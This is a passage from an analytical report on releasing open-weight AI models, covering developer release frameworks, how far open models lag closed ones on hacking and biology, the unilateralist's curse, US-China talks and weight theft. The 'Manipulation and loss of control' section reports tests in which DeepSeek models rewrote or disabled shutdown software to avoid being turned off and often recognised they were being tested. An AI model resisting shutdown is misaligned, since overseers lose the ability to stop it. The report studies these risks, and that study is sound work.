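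These rules could lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a new model is as good at hacking as the best closed model. It would give a criminal gang significant help but could not break into a well-defended company by itself. Under Meta's 2025 framework, this model would be high-risk, and Meta would not have released it in any form before reducing the risk. DeepSeek would place it at L3 and could still publish the weights if it judged that the gang's extra help fell far enough below the red line. OpenAI's decision would depend on whether the help reached its High capability threshold. Thinking Machines could not reuse its argument for Inkling, because nobody could yet download an equally capable model.

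DeepSeek's design is promising because it uses relative levels only to choose which models need close study, and bases the final decision on fixed red lines. But much depends on the red-line analysis, which is the part outsiders can check least. DeepSeek could improve it considerably by publishing the required margin for each risk area before it has a finished model to rate, and by removing the model's refusals as well as the service's filters before testing.

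When these companies say who approves a release, their own staff make the final decision. Newman and colleagues objected to the same arrangement when Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their objection is stronger for released weights because nobody can recall them.

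## Have open-weight models reached levels that closed developers treat as dangerous?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced when one of their closed models reached, or might have reached, a level of ability they consider dangerous. Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones within a year, so these announcements give a rough idea of when models with the same abilities might be available to download.

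### The four announcements

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stricter filters on the hosted service and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic requires these protections for models that could significantly help amateurs make or obtain weapons such as pathogens and use them, and it applied them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that danger, according to *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of an article by Steven Adler, who led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested a later model against the same threshold by checking whether it could help someone with little expertise through the main stages of making a biological weapon. The tests included long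 virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio.

OpenAI announced a similar precaution two months later. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reported in June that the company expected its next models to reach High in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported in July that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, as High in biology and chemistry because it could potentially give that help.

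The other two announcements concern cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, again as a precaution. In September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. This is the only one of the four designations that the developer presented as a finding rather than a precaution.

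Matching Claude Opus 4 therefore doesn't show that an open model is dangerous, because Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 was. A match would still be a reason for concern, because downloaded copies lack the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI added to their hosted models.

### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of the general lag differ. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at about four months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it at about eight after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

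CAISI (2026) combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

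How capable V4 Pro appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, it looked about as capable as models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The next table adds these lags to the announcement dates.

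| Announcement | Basis | Lag applied | When open models should match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for weapons (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | Precaution | 4 to 8 months | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| High in biology and chemistry (ChatGPT Agent, July 2025) | Precaution | 4 to 8 months | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| High in cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) | Precaution | 4 to 7 months | June to September 2026 |
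| Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Finding | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |

If these dates are right, open models should already have matched everything in the table except Astra. But the biology rows assume that open models catch up as quickly in biology as they do in general, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. AISI also doubts that its figures can be used to predict when open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the date for Astra is especially uncertain.

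### Why equal scores don't mean equal danger

Claude Opus 4 scored 78.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in a comparison that CAISI published in December 2025. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model released within days of Opus 4, scored 81.3%. These scores don't establish that R1-0528 was at the ASL-3 level Anthropic announced for Opus 4, because Anthropic was worried about whether a model could guide an amateur through practical work, which GPQA doesn't test.

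Adler makes the same distinction. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after its preview, but he thought this posed little specific risk because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning ability.

A model can also catch up in one subject but not another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, beat Opus 4 by 11 points on one of CAISI's mathematics tests. But it scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, while Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

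Developers' own scores need to be interpreted with particular care. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro-0813, the August version of its model, scored 87.9 on a test of command-line tasks, against 88 for Claude Fable 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*. But Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested.

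Popularity is an even poorer guide. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports a November ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship from July, had 1,488 points, and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer Gemini's answer only about 56% of the time. We can learn almost nothing from this small gap about whether Kimi K3 can break into a network.

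An open model can also be more dangerous than a closed model with the same score. When Concordia attacked V4-Pro-0813 with jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails out. Open models are also often cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, though this helps only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.

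### Cyberattack

The best evidence that an open model has matched one of the four designations comes from AISI's short cyber tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, including reverse engineering, cryptography and finding flaws in websites. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released with open weights in June 2026, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so an open model had caught up with it on these tasks in four months. This doesn't independently confirm the first date in the table, because AISI derived its four-month lag from the same comparison.

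Open models did worse in longer attacks. AISI tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI could not tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. It gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

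Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together shortly before Moonshot published the weights. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished in six and seven.

With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it access. But the simulated network was designed with a route through it, has no defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off an alarm.

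The difference was clearer on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the leading closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, and they call the assessment preliminary.

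The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A developer that trains its model on a hosted model's answers will collect few examples of advanced hacking if the hosted model refuses to help with it. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the gap could close quickly once a developer found another source of training data.

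A November 2026 test points in the other direction. The Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications built for the test, so no model could have trained on them. It gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate, as part of a team of four AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, the same as the best of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

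This result is more consistent with the government tests than it seems. Following up a lead in a web application is much easier than attacking a modern browser, and a large gap is unlikely on a task that several models can do well. The closed models' ordinary safeguards may also have lowered their scores. The test does show that open models can match closed ones at some common kinds of hacking, especially with good software built around them.

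Open models have therefore matched a model that OpenAI treated as High, at least on short tasks, and the evidence from Kimi K3 suggests they are getting closer on long ones. They have not shown abilities close to the Critical level. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models in July, before OpenAI released Astra. Concordia found in November that V4-Pro-0813 could help people find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Neither assessment compared an open model with Astra.

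### Biological and chemical weapons

Direct evidence about biology is much scarcer, although two of the four announcements concern it and the expected dates passed months ago. CAISI did not test whether DeepSeek V4 Pro could help anyone make a weapon, and AISI's comparison covered only cyber tasks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against its own High threshold in August 2025 and concluded that the model fell short even after fine-tuning, but open models have improved considerably since then.

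In the most relevant recent assessment, Concordia found that V4-Pro-0813 beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Concordia thinks the model may help people who lack the relevant knowledge with some tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

That doesn't place the model at High. Jackson mentions an April 2025 study in which models such as GPT-4o outperformed most human virologists on a test of expert knowledge and laboratory methods, but OpenAI did not treat any model as High in biology until July. Concordia compared V4-Pro-0813 with its own predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer than Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, the two models that prompted the announcements,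 so a model could be well behind GPT-5.6 Sol and still be ahead of both.

Concordia also tested the model only through an API, and did not fine-tune it as an attacker could. DeepSeek paid for the work, but it agreed the fee in advance and could not change or block the findings. The greater limitation is that V4-Pro-0813 was not the most dangerous open model in any of the five areas. A test of whether open models have reached the ASL-3 level should use the strongest ones. More outside checks are under way. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Z.AI worked with Concordia in September to examine the risks of its open models, and that Tencent had two companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, review Hy4.

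Some open models probably now contain as much knowledge of dangerous biology as Claude Opus 4 did, though this is unproven. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggested that general benchmark scores predict this kind of knowledge fairly well, and open models now score far higher than Opus 4 on ordinary science. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA in April 2026, one point below Opus 4.6. Even for closed models, the 2026 trial did not settle whether such knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory.

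The lack of tests is more serious in light of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, because a developer that applied it to a strong open model would have to rule out significant help with biological weapons before publishing the weights. Concordia's findings on V4-Pro-0813 do not rule out such help.

There is even less evidence to compare on chemical weapons. OpenAI's High designation covers chemistry along with biology, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic concentrates on biology and does not test for chemical risks. Concordia found that V4-Pro-0813 had substantial knowledge of chemistry but was weaker than the strongest models it tested in both advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an open model gives a novice as much help with chemical weapons as ChatGPT Agent might have.

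### Manipulation and loss of control

None of the four announcements covers manipulation or loss of control, so there is no designated closed model to compare open models with on either danger. Independent testers have still examined both.

Concordia found that V4-Pro-0813 was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid arguing for harmful positions, though still less likely than the other models in the comparison.

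On loss of control, Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Fangcun AI got a similar figure when it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public API. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that this model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

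Both groups caution that the models often recognised they were being tested. The large effect of a single instruction also suggests that these models were mostly trying to finish their tasks. This behaviour is still a problem for anyone who runs the model without the instruction, but it is quite different from being able to escape determined efforts to stop it. Concordia found little of that ability in its other tests.

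## Does one developer's restraint matter if others release?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model's weights prevents harm only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. By late 2026, several companies in more than one country might be able to do that. Some might release a dangerous model because they wrongly think it is safe, and others might do so knowingly because they would otherwise lose customers to a rival that released one. An agreement that solves one of these problems may not help with the other.

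### The most optimistic judgement decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the problem of mistaken judgement the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. All of them mean well, and most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so his opinion alone decides the outcome for everyone.

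In the mathematical version, each of N developers estimates the value of a release, and each estimate contains a random error. If the release would do more harm than good, let p be the chance that any one developer mistakenly thinks otherwise. When the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With two developers the chance is 19%, and with twenty it is 88%.

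If ten developers each estimate how safe a model is, averaging their estimates would cancel out many of the errors. But the developer with the highest estimate decides whether the model is released, and that estimate tends to be too high. The group will almost never withhold a safe model by mistake. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, all ten will withhold it only once in ten billion times.

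In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a release has the same value whoever makes it. That is roughly true of ten developers with similarly capable AI models. If one developer is far ahead, only it can decide whether to release a model that capable, and the curse doesn't apply until the others catch up.

The 65% also depends on the developers' errors being independent, but real developers share benchmarks, research papers and outside testers. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If they shared their errors half the time, it would be about 38%. Shared errors make a mistaken release less likely, but they also make agreement less reassuring, because ten developers passing a model on the same test provide no more evidence than one.

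### Remedies for mistaken judgement

One of the three remedies that Bostrom and his co-authors propose is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning. This may be enough if one of them has simply missed something. But a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and people with the same facts often still disagree.

Developers that can't share evidence can each set a stricter standard for release. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer should estimate the value of releasing a model on the assumption that every other developer has decided against it. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, two developers should each require an estimated benefit of 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates, and four should each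 require a benefit as large as the typical error. If a stricter standard reduced each of ten developers' chance of wrongly deciding to release from 10% to 1%, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to just under 10%.

The third remedy is to let the group decide, for example by majority vote, even if a member still disagrees. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly voting for release, the chance that six or more do so is about one in 7,000. If they all rely on the same flawed test, the chance stays at 10%, so independent testing matters as much as the vote. In 1974, American microbiologists did something similar without a formal vote. They stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where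 they agreed on guidelines.

History doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's Curse* acknowledges such cases, and a reply, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this as a concession that the historical record does not support conformity. The original paper suggests that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Developers could also defer to the group only on models that might cause a catastrophe, and remain free to publish the rest.

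A developer should also ask why others are withholding their weights. If nine rivals tested similar models and found them dangerous, the tenth developer has good reason to doubt its own favourable test result. But if the rivals are withholding weights because they make money from hosted access, the developer can learn very little about the danger from their decision.

### When releasing pays

Bostrom and his co-authors assume that everyone wants what is best for all. Suppose instead that two developers, A and B, know that their models are dangerous. A developer that releases alone gains users worth 4, and its rival loses users worth 2. Misuse then lowers each company's payoff by 3, through attacks on its systems and loss of public trust. If both release, neither gains users, and the misuse is no worse because attackers needed only one model. The table shows the result for A, then for B.

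| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −5, +1 |
| A releases | +1, −5 | −3, −3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by releasing: it gets +1 instead of 0 if B withholds, and −3 instead of −5 if B releases. B is in the same position, so both release and get −3, although both would have got 0 by withholding. Sharing test results won't help, because neither has made a mistake about the danger. A promise won't hold either, because each gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 2 for releasing would change the outcome, and so would a law that binds both.

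If releasing alone gained a developer users worth only 2, its payoff would be −1, so it would prefer to withhold as long as its rival did too. It would still release if it expected its rival to. The two developers would then need only a promise they both trust and a way to check it, though competition law may prevent such an agreement.

The incentive to release is strongest for companies that compete by being open. Inc. Russia, a business site, describes openness as one of DeepSeek's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic. If DeepSeek withheld its best models, customers that must keep data on their own machines could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Closed developers have the opposite incentive. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still depend on selling access to closed models, although Google and OpenAI signed the open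 letter in defence of open weights.

In practice, the two problems make each other worse. A company that will gain users from a release is more likely to accept a reassuring test result without checking it. Its errors are then biased towards release rather than random.

### "Somebody else will release it anyway"

In December 2025 DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says the model was probably not dangerous, but warns that American companies might respond by releasing dangerous models of their own, on the grounds that such models will exist anyway.

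The answer depends on how soon a rival will release, how capable its model will be, how certain the release is, and which safeguards will survive in the weights. Suppose publishing a model would lead to ten extra successful attacks a month for two years, after which defences would be good enough to stop them. The next table shows how many attacks the developer would prevent by withholding the model, assuming that two equally dangerous models would lead to no more attacks than one.

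| What the rival does | Attacks prevented over two years |
|---|---|
| Publishes an equally dangerous model the same week | 0 |
| Publishes one after four months | 40 |
| Has a 90% chance of publishing one after four months, and otherwise never does | 60 |
| Has a 50% chance of doing so | 140 |
| Publishes a model after four months that causes six attacks a month | 120 |

The rival's model in the last row could be less dangerous because it is weaker or because its developer filtered its training data. In the third row, even a 10% chance that the rival won't release raises the benefit of withholding by half.

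"Somebody else will release it" is a good argument only when the other release is coming soon, nearly certain and about as dangerous. These conditions often hold for a developer whose model is slightly better than the best open one, because several others may be weeks from matching it. A frontier developer can rarely make this argument, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to eight months. The argument also weakened during 2026, as Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model and DeepSeek wrote down conditions for withholding its own weights.

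A four-month delay can be valuable even if it only postpones the harm. At Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons, it would save about 33,000 lives in expectation. The delay is more valuable if defenders use it to prepare.

### Distillation

A rival can also shorten the delay by distilling the withheld model if its developer hosts it. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, all without the weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 per million tokens in early 2025. At that price, a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000, which is little for a company that trains large models. If distillation meant that an equivalent open model appeared after four months instead of eight, withholding would prevent 40 attacks in the example instead of 80.

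Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies get around part of the US restrictions on chips. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, but can't produce a model equal to them. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on Claude (Mint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

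These are claims by a company that competes with Alibaba and by a government that competes with China. Even if Alibaba did collect the answers, that would not show how much of its models' ability came from them, because a developer that copies answers also does its own training and research. No one can tell from the size of the lag how much each contributed.

The July letter describes distillation as a standard technique for improving and checking models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. It opposes sweeping restrictions on distillation. However, Formosa Deportiva's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI company isnt advocating for ban* reports that the letter recommends "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful distillation, and that Amodei agrees. The remaining dispute is over which distillation should be unlawful. A small company that trains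 a customer-service model on a few thousand answers poses no obvious danger, but a rule written to stop Alibaba could easily apply to it too.

Distillation copies only what the hosted model will output, which may explain Kimi K3's weakness at advanced hacking. A rival can still copy general reasoning and add dangerous knowledge from elsewhere. A closed developer can slow distillation by watching for accounts that send unusually many systematic questions, or by offering its most dangerous model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

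### Does restraint spread?

Supporters of withholding sometimes argue that one developer's restraint sets an example for others. The GPT-2 case gives mixed evidence. While OpenAI was withholding the full model in 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their version more than two months before OpenAI released the original. This broadly fits the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's decision to release is enough to undo the restraint of the others.

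The Chinese developers' behaviour in late 2026 looks more like a norm. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of their new models in October and November, Alibaba kept its flagship closed, and DeepSeek published its policy in December. But the companies had other reasons to change course around then, including the government's proposed export ban. In September, according to Actualno, China's standards committee also warned for the first time, in a new safety framework, that the strongest models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. The models had also become more dangerous, which could have led each company to the same conclusion independently.

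Good testing practice has spread slowly. Seven months after OpenAI reported its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, no other developer of a frontier open model had reported doing the same.

DeepSeek's policy could spread restraint even if no developer imitates another, because its stricter conditions start at the level of the strongest open model. If Moonshot withholds a better model, that level doesn't rise, and DeepSeek has to examine its own next model more closely than if Moonshot had published. This works only if DeepSeek follows its policy.

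### The United States and China

An American law against publishing dangerous weights would bind American developers, but it would not stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent model that anyone, including Americans, could download. Bostrom and his co-authors describe this problem in general terms. If everyone defers to national law, the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries, and the country with the most favorable view of a release decides for all the others.

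If Chinese developers withhold weights, American developers don't have to do so either. Bessent told Congress that the United States needs more open models to compete with China, so Washington might treat Chinese withholding as an opportunity. The Chinese government has also encouraged openness. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports.

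Distrust makes agreement harder. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

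They went further in the autumn of 2026, though not on open weights:

- On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that controls on chip exports were not part of the talks.
- Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel and to begin a regular dialogue on AI. The White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would have to tell each other, according to the Greek site InfoCom.
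- On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command.
- On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.
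- On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

None of the reported terms mentions open weights. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued a written declaration in Shenzhen, but Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says it was about nuclear war and nuclear proliferation.

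Pre-release testing is the topic under discussion that has the most to do with publishing weights. If Chinese and American testers compared methods, each side could find mistakes the other had missed, which would help with the problem of judgement but would not remove the incentive to release first. The incident channel would help mainly after something had gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

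An agreement on open weights would also not address the main concern in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), which is that an authoritarian government could build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. Amodei considers it irrelevant whether the weights of those models are public.

Such an agreement would still be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, because a company can't publish a model's weights in secret the way a country can hide a missile. Once the weights are public, the other side can test them. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 even before its weights came out. The agreement would have to require testing before release, because by the time testers could prove a violation from published weights, people would already have copied them. It would also need to take effect without waiting for every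 country that has a capable developer. If ten countries had to sign and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, the agreement would fail about 65% of the time.

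## Does withholding work if the weights can be stolen?

Even if every capable developer agreed to withhold a dangerous model, somebody could steal the weights. A thief would get the model without the filters, monitoring and account bans that justify a looser limit for hosted access.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that someone who already had such a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

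### Secret theft and public leaks

The harm from theft depends on who gets a copy. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret to preserve its advantage. Its hackers and spies could use the model, and its engineers could study it to improve their own models. But the amateurs in Greenblatt's estimate, who might use a model to make a biological weapon, would get no help from it.

A public leak would give everyone the model, as publication would, but the developer would have had no chance to remove dangerous knowledge or warn defenders first. Software companies and DNA suppliers would at least know about the leak and could respond. A secret theft may go unnoticed for years, and it can still become a public leak if the thief's security is poor.

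The best-known leak is that of Meta's first LLaMA large language models. Meta announced them in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get the copies back. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The second was a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

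Both models seem to have leaked through people who had received the weights legitimately, so there is good reason to treat approved downloads as a much weaker form of withholding than hosted access. Neither model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The two cases are also weak evidence of how often theft happens, because a state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to hide it.

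### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND's report identified 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level adds measures to those of the level below, and the table gives only examples.

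| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Kinds of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Basic precautions, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | Good ordinary company security |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee | Few copies, few people with access, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them |
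| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | Much stricter isolation and physical protection of the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, specially designed hardware and tight limits on outgoing data |

RAND points out that the weights of frontier models can take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. At a gigabyte a second, a terabyte would leave a data centre in about 17 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing data to a megabyte a second, the same theft would take almost 12 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The model could still send users about 250,000 tokens a second, because text takes up very little space.

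Hosted access makes the highest security level hard to reach, because a model that serves customers has to be connected to the internet. According to SecurityWeek, the RAND report concluded that protecting such a model from the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take five years to put in place, which would mean about 2029. One such measure is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted and decrypts them for processing.

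Competitors can also gain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind a model, which is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass on some of it in a short conversation. Competitors can also copy abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90% to 99%.

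### How secure are developers now?

The security standard that Anthropic adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was designed to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not state hackers who targeted the company specifically. That puts it below RAND's SL4. In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND writes only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels.

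Anthropic has since looked for weaknesses in its internal systems and fixed more than 18,000. Amodei called this typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* agrees, citing higher numbers from other companies that used Claude Mythos to search their software. If so, a developer that hasn't done such a search probably has thousands of similar weaknesses. But the number of fixes doesn't show how secure a system is, because one remaining flaw in the wrong place may be enough for a thief.

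Developers of open models now face the problem of theft too. A company that publishes all its weights has to protect them only until release, but if it withholds its most dangerous model, it has to protect that model for as long as it remains dangerous. 程 reports that DeepSeek promises in its policy to secure its models and infrastructure against theft and unauthorised release.

### How long does secrecy last?

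Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody steals a model's weights. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The chance that the model is still secret after two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the yearly chance of theft is q and stays the same, the chance that the model is still secret after n years is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

The next table also uses the earlier example in which publishing a model leads to ten extra attacks a month for two years, or 240 in all. It assumes that every theft immediately becomes a public leak and that no rival publishes an equivalent model.

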